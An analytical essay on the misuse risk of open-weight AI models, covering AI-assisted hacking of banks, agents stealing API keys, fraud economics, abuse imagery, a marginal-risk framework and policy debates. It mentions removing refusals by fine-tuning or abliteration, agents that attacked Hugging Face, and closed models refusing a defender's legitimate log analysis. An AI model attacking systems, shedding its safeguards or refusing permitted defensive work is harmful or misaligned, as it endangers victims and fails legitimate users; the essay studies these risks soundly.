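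None of these reports describes attackers fine-tuning a model or using an abliterated one. The attackers don't seem to have run private copies either. The hacker in Unit 42's report used DeepSeek's own API, and the bank attacker probably reached the model through a reseller, according to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks*. So the companies that ran the models could have blocked the requests. OpenAI blocked requests from the hacker in Unit 42's report when he tried one of its models, and it disabled an account it believes was his.

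These cases are better evidence about the effects of weak provider safeguards than about the effects of public weights. Open weights still matter, because an attacker banned by one host can look for another or run the model on rented machines. But attackers have so far had little reason to run models themselves, because a hosted service is cheaper, needs no set-up and, in DeepSeek's case, seldom refused requests.

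Attackers don't always pay for the AI they use. Amazon found that ARTEX agents spent about a month stealing the access keys that other companies use to pay for AI services, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. The agents tested the keys and used them to pay for further theft. Their records list hundreds of targets, but Amazon stresses that the attackers didn't necessarily breach all of them.

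The company Censys found 1,465 ARTEX control panels open to the internet, but only 155 of those machines also ran another tool that attackers commonly use, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*. Some of the others may belong to legitimate testers, so the number of ARTEX users doesn't show how many are criminals. The developer withdrew the program in October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate.

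Speed may be the most important change for defenders. The FBI says ARTEX makes a lot of noise on a network, which should help security teams spot it, but some attackers gained high-level access within three hours. A company whose security staff don't look at alarms until the next morning would be almost as exposed as the simulated networks. *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools* (Otto, 2026) describes a 90-day campaign that the FBI began on December 1 to help organisations defend themselves against such fast attacks.

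### Criminal chatbots and fraud

Criminals also sell chatbots to each other. Casper and colleagues cite research from 2025 that found versions of open-weight models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. Fine-tuning clearly plays a part in these products, but their existence doesn't prove that anyone has used them to commit a crime. Nor do the 32 forum listings and nine malware generators found by earlier surveys. A chatbot advertised as criminal may also be a jailbroken commercial model under a new name rather than a modified open model, and few buyers could tell the difference.

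Fraudsters have less need for a specially trained model. A fraudulent message asking a customer to confirm a payment can have the same wording as a real one from the bank, so a model has no reason to refuse to write it unless the user reveals what it is for.

The quality of the model also matters less than one might expect. If a fraudster sends 100,000 messages of 300 tokens each, the 30 million tokens cost him $30 at $1 per million. If one recipient in 20,000 loses $2,000, he takes in $10,000. A model that was ten times cheaper would add only $27 to his profit, while one that fooled twice as many people would add $10,000. He would therefore pay for a more convincing model, but a short message can only be so convincing, and older models already write fluently in many languages. His remaining difficulties are getting messages past spam filters, keeping victims talking and moving the money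 without getting caught.

A stronger model could help more with frauds that involve long conversations or impersonating a particular person. One group in Amazon's findings used live deepfakes, which replace a person's face during a video call, to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. This is a confirmed attempt at fraud with AI, but Cybernews doesn't identify the model used, so the case isn't evidence about open weights or fine-tuning.

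Hacking can also give scammers information to use in fraud. After the bank breaches, South Korea's financial regulator warned affected customers to expect phishing and loan scams. Whatever model a scammer uses, he can write a far more believable message if he knows that the target has applied for a loan.

### Abuse imagery

Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues, who cite a 2024 report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online and works to have it removed. The evidence for this confirmed misuse is more direct than for most other harms, because each image an analyst finds is itself illegal. With text models, analysts who only have download counts must guess what people did with the model.

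Casper and colleagues cite these models as an example of open-weight models that people fine-tune and share specifically for harmful purposes. Fine-tuning therefore matters here in a way it doesn't for hacking. Developers of image models can remove sexual images and pictures of children from the training data, and many also try to block sexual requests. An offender has to undo these measures or download a model from someone who already has.

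The other obstacles are low. Many image models are small enough to run on a good home computer, so the hardware costs that keep Kimi K3 out of most people's reach don't apply. The offender needs no expertise to judge the result because he can see whether it is what he wanted. The model's output is also the harm itself, whereas a novice with instructions for a weapon still has to build it and may fail.

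AI-generated abuse imagery can harm real children. Offenders can make it from photographs of them, and police who find a realistic picture may have to spend time working out whether it shows a child who needs rescuing. When an offender runs a private copy of a model, there is no provider to report him.

The foundation's report is from 2024, and image models have improved considerably since then. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues still described modified open models as the most common tools, but they relied on the older evidence. More recent figures could change the estimate of how much of this material comes from open models, but they are unlikely to change the conclusion that offenders fine-tune and use such models. This makes abuse imagery the clearest case in which the first three premises of the argument all hold.

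## Extra risk compared with what is already available

A modified image model lets an offender do something that was much harder before, but a fraudster or hacker may gain far less from each new language model because they can often already get one nearly as good. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that debates about open release should focus on marginal risk, the extra risk compared with closed models or existing technology such as web search.

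Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating the extra risk from an open model. Researchers first describe the attacker and the attack, then establish how much of this harm already happens and how well existing defences cope. Next, they assess what an open model adds and how easily defenders could adapt. Finally, they state the assumptions behind their answer. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. None of the six showed an increase in risk by itself, though Kapoor and colleagues didn't conclude that they were wrong.

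They also tried the method on two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same ones. They judged the marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without consent to be considerable. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but a fine-tuned model let someone with no skill make them, often on a phone or laptop.

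Kapoor and colleagues' judgement about hacking is now out of date. In early 2024, they knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models for hacking, but in 2026 attackers used DeepSeek's models against banks and foreign ministries. The judgement also assumed that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools.

### A worked example

For a single kind of attack, the idea comes down roughly to:

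marginal risk = N × (p_new − p_alt) × H − D

N is the number of attackers, p_new is their chance of success with the new model, and p_alt is their chance with the best alternative. H is the harm from one successful attack. D is the additional harm that defenders prevent by using the new model.

In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 criminals a year each make one serious attempt to break into a small company, and a successful break-in costs the victim $100,000. With a new open-weight model, 6% of the attempts succeed. Defenders who use the model prevent $500,000 of harm a year.

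| What the criminals would otherwise use | Chance of success without the release | Harm the release adds | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 1% | $5.0 million | $4.5 million |
| A closed model, despite its safeguards | 4% | $2.0 million | $1.5 million |
| An older open-weight model | 5% | $1.0 million | $0.5 million |

Without the new model, criminals who can choose would use the older open model rather than web search, so the best estimate of the new model's marginal risk is $0.5 million. A study that compared the new model only with web search would overestimate that risk by a factor of nine.

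The figure for the closed model assumes that 8% of criminals would succeed if the model cooperated, and that its safeguards stop half of those. If the safeguards stopped only a quarter, 6% would succeed with the closed model, and the new release would add no risk. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed model is safer without checking how well its safeguards work.

The result also depends on the other terms. If defenders prevented $1.2 million of harm instead of $500,000, the release would reduce total harm even compared with the older open model. But the new model might be easy enough to use that it attracted 200 people who would never have tried otherwise. They would add another $1.2 million in harm, more than the release adds through the original 1,000 criminals.

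Studies also differ in what they compare a model with. The Boston laboratory trial compared models only with the internet, so even a clear result would have measured uplift, not the marginal risk of releasing one more model. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models and with a closed one. Wallace and colleagues say they gave such comparisons more weight than in OpenAI's earlier releases because the company cannot meaningfully intervene once the weights are public.

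Even a perfect estimate of marginal risk wouldn't be enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits of release, or count what people lose when a developer keeps a model closed. It also can't include dangers nobody has thought of.

### Ten releases that each pass

Suppose a regulator in the same invented world allows any release that adds less than $1.5 million of harm a year. Ten models come out in turn, and each raises the criminals' chance of success by one percentage point. Leaving defenders aside, each model adds $1 million of harm a year, so the regulator allows it. After the tenth release, the chance of success has risen from 5% to 15%, and the criminals cause $10 million more harm a year than before the first.

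The total could grow faster if each model raised the chance of success by a fifth. That chance would reach 31% after ten releases, and the tenth model alone would add more than $5 million. The regulator's dollar limit would catch this, but a rule that applied only to models much more dangerous than the last one would not.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, in which many small increases add up to a technology that nobody would have approved all at once. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let risk grow exponentially. It calls comparing each open release only with the previous one "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". Wallace and colleagues, who had given the same warning, recommend considering absolute risk as well as the extra risk.

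*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that several leading open models performed about as well as gpt-oss on one of OpenAI's biology tests. The developer of any of these models could have said that releasing it would add little risk beyond what was already available, even though the best models on the test scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

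Comparing an open model with a closed one is also a problem because the closed model's developer may withdraw it. Suppose a developer released an open model on the grounds that the equally capable GPT-4.1 was already available. That justification would no longer hold once OpenAI shut GPT-4.1 down, but people would still have copies of the open model.

The marginal test still correctly measures how much harm a developer would prevent by withholding one model. If nine similar models are already public, withholding the tenth prevents only the harm that the tenth would add. But every developer can truthfully make this argument, so none of them has a reason to limit the total harm.

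### An absolute limit

A regulator could instead set a level of ability above which nobody may publish a model's weights, whatever else is available. With a limit at an 8% chance of success, only the first three of the ten models would pass. Similarly, the 2025 safety report recommends that companies or regulators first decide how much risk is tolerable, and only then use marginal risk to judge individual releases.

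The regulator would struggle to decide where to set the limit. Testers score models on examinations and simulations, but nobody can reliably convert those scores into a probability of real harm. Even the Boston trial didn't establish whether models help novices finish. A limit based on such uncertain evidence could keep harmless models closed or allow dangerous ones to be released.

A released model can also become more capable when people fine-tune it or connect it to better software. A limit would therefore have to apply to the model an attacker could make from the weights, with some allowance for improvements that testers haven't anticipated.

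The hardest problem is a developer who ignores the limit. Once one company has published a model above the limit, keeping an equally capable model closed prevents little harm and deprives honest users of its benefits. An exception that allows others to release equally capable models seems reasonable, but it would let the least cautious developer set the limit for everyone. So a limit can only work well if it covers nearly all developers who could reach it, including those in China and the United States.

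A regulator could combine the two approaches by using an absolute limit for the worst harms and marginal risk for less severe ones. An absolute limit would suit biological weapons better than hacking, because the abilities that help hackers are often the same ones that defenders need.

### What a four-month lag would buy

The length of AISI's "adaptation buffer" depends on how far open models trail closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its index of ability was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the lag for hacking alone was 6 to 7 months in October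 2026.

Raschka's figure of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro is shorter, probably in part because he measured one strong model on its release day. The lag normally grows after that, as closed developers release new models.

These estimates are also less precise than they look. Epoch AI scored Kimi K2.6 at 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3 that includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.2. The newsletter Interconnects notes that the gap on Epoch AI's index has mostly stayed between three and seven months since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It calls such comparisons incomplete because the tests give models a very simple set-up instead of the agent software they are trained to use.

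Restricting open releases could lengthen the lag between closed models and the open-weight models that match them, though one company acting alone might add very little. Suppose three open-weight developers match a dangerous closed model after 4, 5 and 8 months. Defenders gain one month if only the first developer withholds its model, and four months if the first two do.

In cybersecurity, a few months can be very useful, because a company could first give its closed model to software makers, who could look for flaws and fix them before attackers had anything comparable. Some fixes take only days. Hugging Face announced the attack by OpenAI's agents in the same week it detected it, and by then it had closed the flaws that let them in and rebuilt the affected machines. But fixes help only the people who install them, and many old devices never get updates. A stronger model may also find flaws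 that the last one missed, so defenders would have to repeat the work with each generation.

Biological defences take much longer. Amodei worries that capable models could let people turn viruses into pandemic weapons quickly and with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme. That example is slightly more encouraging than he implies, because regulators authorised the first vaccines about seven months after the programme began, although manufacturing them and vaccinating the population took much longer. A four-month lag would cover a ninth of a three-year defence programme.

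Governments would have to start slow work, such as improving vaccine production, before any model had the dangerous ability, so a short lag helps least with biological threats, which critics of open release fear most. Wallace and colleagues also call for more investment in defences against these threats. Critics could reasonably conclude that biological risks require a much longer delay, while defenders of release could conclude that governments should prepare now and not count on any delay.

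### The July 2026 letter

The release of Kimi K3 turned this into a public dispute. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of copying American models through distillation. On July 24, technology companies responded with an open letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). PPC Land reported that the letter had 77 signatories when Amodei replied three days later. By August 3 it had more than 270, including OpenAI and Meta.

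Much of the letter is about economics. Open weights let a hospital or a small company build on an advanced model without training its own, keep control of its data and avoid depending on a single supplier. The signatories argue that competition also lowers prices and spreads the benefits of AI more widely. They ask for start-ups and researchers to get more computing power, and for policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

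The letter concedes that modified versions of a released model are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that defenders need comparable models, and points out that closed models can also be breached or misused, and can fail in ways outsiders don't see. If a few closed models dominated the market, a failure in one could affect many people. The letter compares open models to open-source software, which many programmers can inspect and improve.

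The comparison with software is only partly convincing, because openness has helped people understand tampering much more than it has helped them fix it. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, its maintainers can usually correct the code and publish a new version. Nobody has found a reliable fix for tampering, and even if someone did, an attacker could keep using the old version of the model.

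Many signatories also have money at stake. Shepard (2026) pointed out in Fortune that wider use of open models could increase chip sales for companies such as Nvidia. Other signatories host open models or build products with them. Anthropic, which didn't sign, sells access to closed models and would benefit from restrictions on cheaper rivals. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show that either side is wrong.

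### When closed models refused to help a defender

The best evidence for the letter's claim about defenders comes from the attack on Hugging Face that same month. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wanted to use AI to analyse a record of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents. The closed models it tried first blocked the requests because they contained large numbers of real attack commands.

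Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model helped the company reconstruct what had happened, work out which passwords and keys the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran privately, no stolen credentials or attack data left the company.

This is a real example of the D in the formula, and it undermines the 2024 assumption that defenders would have better access to the best tools. The attacking agents faced no usage policy, while the victim did. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and researcher at King's College London, similarly argued in CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* that safeguards which restrict legitimate defenders put them at a disadvantage as long as attackers can get capable models elsewhere.

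The case is weaker evidence of how large D is. Hugging Face had already detected the attack when it used GLM-5.2, so the benefit was a faster investigation. GLM-5.2 was also already public. A fair estimate of the benefit and risk of releasing a stronger model therefore has to compare it with GLM-5.2 for both, counting only the additional time it would save and the additional help it would give attackers.

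Verified access to closed models could provide some of the same benefit. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme within days. Shrenik Kothari, a financial analyst, told CNA that AI companies should control who gets which abilities instead of removing their safeguards. But such a programme helps in an emergency only if the victim has already joined, and the victim must still send sensitive data to another company. Hugging Face recommends that defenders test a capable model on their own machines before an attack. It also says the incident "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

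### Amodei's reply

In Anthropic's July 27 post, Amodei denies that the company ever sought a ban on open-weight models. He calls those without dangerous abilities "a public good" and agrees with the letter that they widen access, give customers more control and increase competition for at least some uses. He also thinks banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop misuse, because criminals and terrorists are unlikely to operate as legitimate American businesses.

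His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. He thinks it doesn't matter for this risk whether the model is open. He proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips and stopping large-scale distillation. His second concern is misuse by attackers, where he thinks open models may carry more risk because developers have so little control over them.

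To address that second concern, he wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for dangers in hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model reliably does what its developers intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. This would work only if China took part, which he thinks is possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

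Amodei disputes the letter's claim about safeguards and also rejects the idea that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks tests should settle both questions. Tests can measure what a model can do, including after tampering, but they are much less able to predict whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it over several years, because that depends on how many of each use the model and how quickly institutions adapt.

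Amodei also doesn't explain what should happen when an open model fails mandatory testing. If its developer then couldn't publish the weights, the tests would set an absolute limit on the abilities of open models. This restriction would be much narrower than a ban on open models, but the letter prefers protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei would act on evidence that a model could do serious harm, before anyone has been hurt.

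Waiting for demonstrated harm is more defensible when a mistake is small or reversible. Governments could learn from early cases of fraud and adjust, but the first demonstration of harm from biological weapons might be an epidemic, and a developer could not withdraw the model afterwards. The letter's standard is therefore poorly suited to the most severe risks, even if its economic arguments are right.

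### What rules and frameworks ask of developers

The European Union's AI Act partly exempts open models from its requirements, as Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024. As passed that year, the Act does not extend this exemption to models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they publish the weights. A voluntary EU code of practice from July 2025 adds that safeguards should withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks.

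Refusal training alone would hardly meet that description for a model anyone can download. A developer who followed the code would have to make the model hard to tamper with, leave dangerous knowledge out of it, or show that it poses no unacceptable risk even after tampering.

Many open models have fallen below the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10²⁴ calculations to train and Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴, or about half of what triggers the presumption. For larger models, a common approximation is:

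calculations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so it would cross the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens. That is plausible for a model of its size, but Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much data it used.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model also takes on the duties of a developer if, as a rough criterion, the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing refusals takes well under a thousandth, so a person who publishes an abliterated model would normally be far below that threshold. Other laws may still apply to what people do with the model, but in practice these rules put most of the responsibility for tampering on the original developer, who has to anticipate it before release.

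Kapoor and colleagues found that responsibility for the safety of open models was unclear. They recommended that developers publish the precautions they take and the ones they expect others to take.

Some developers have begun to address tampering in their own procedures. OpenAI attacked gpt-oss before release and judged the result against the levels in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In November 2026 Z.ai, the developer of GLM, and the safety organisation Concordia AI went further with guidance specifically for open releases. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists tampering among the main risks. The framework applies only to models near the frontier, to avoid burdening the many smaller ones.

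"Red lines" mark unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines" are early warnings that call for stronger precautions. To judge how close a model is to these lines, developers consider its abilities, who might misuse it, where people will use it and how well society could cope. Tse and colleagues argue that dangerous abilities should trigger precautions at a lower level in an open model than in a closed one. For example, if a company's safeguards stopped 90% of misuse of a closed model, an open model only a tenth as dangerous per attempt would cause the same total harm.

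This is a marked change for Z.ai, which published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 in June. But the framework is voluntary, and Z.ai will find it hardest to follow if one of its models crosses a risk threshold just after a competitor has released an equally capable model.
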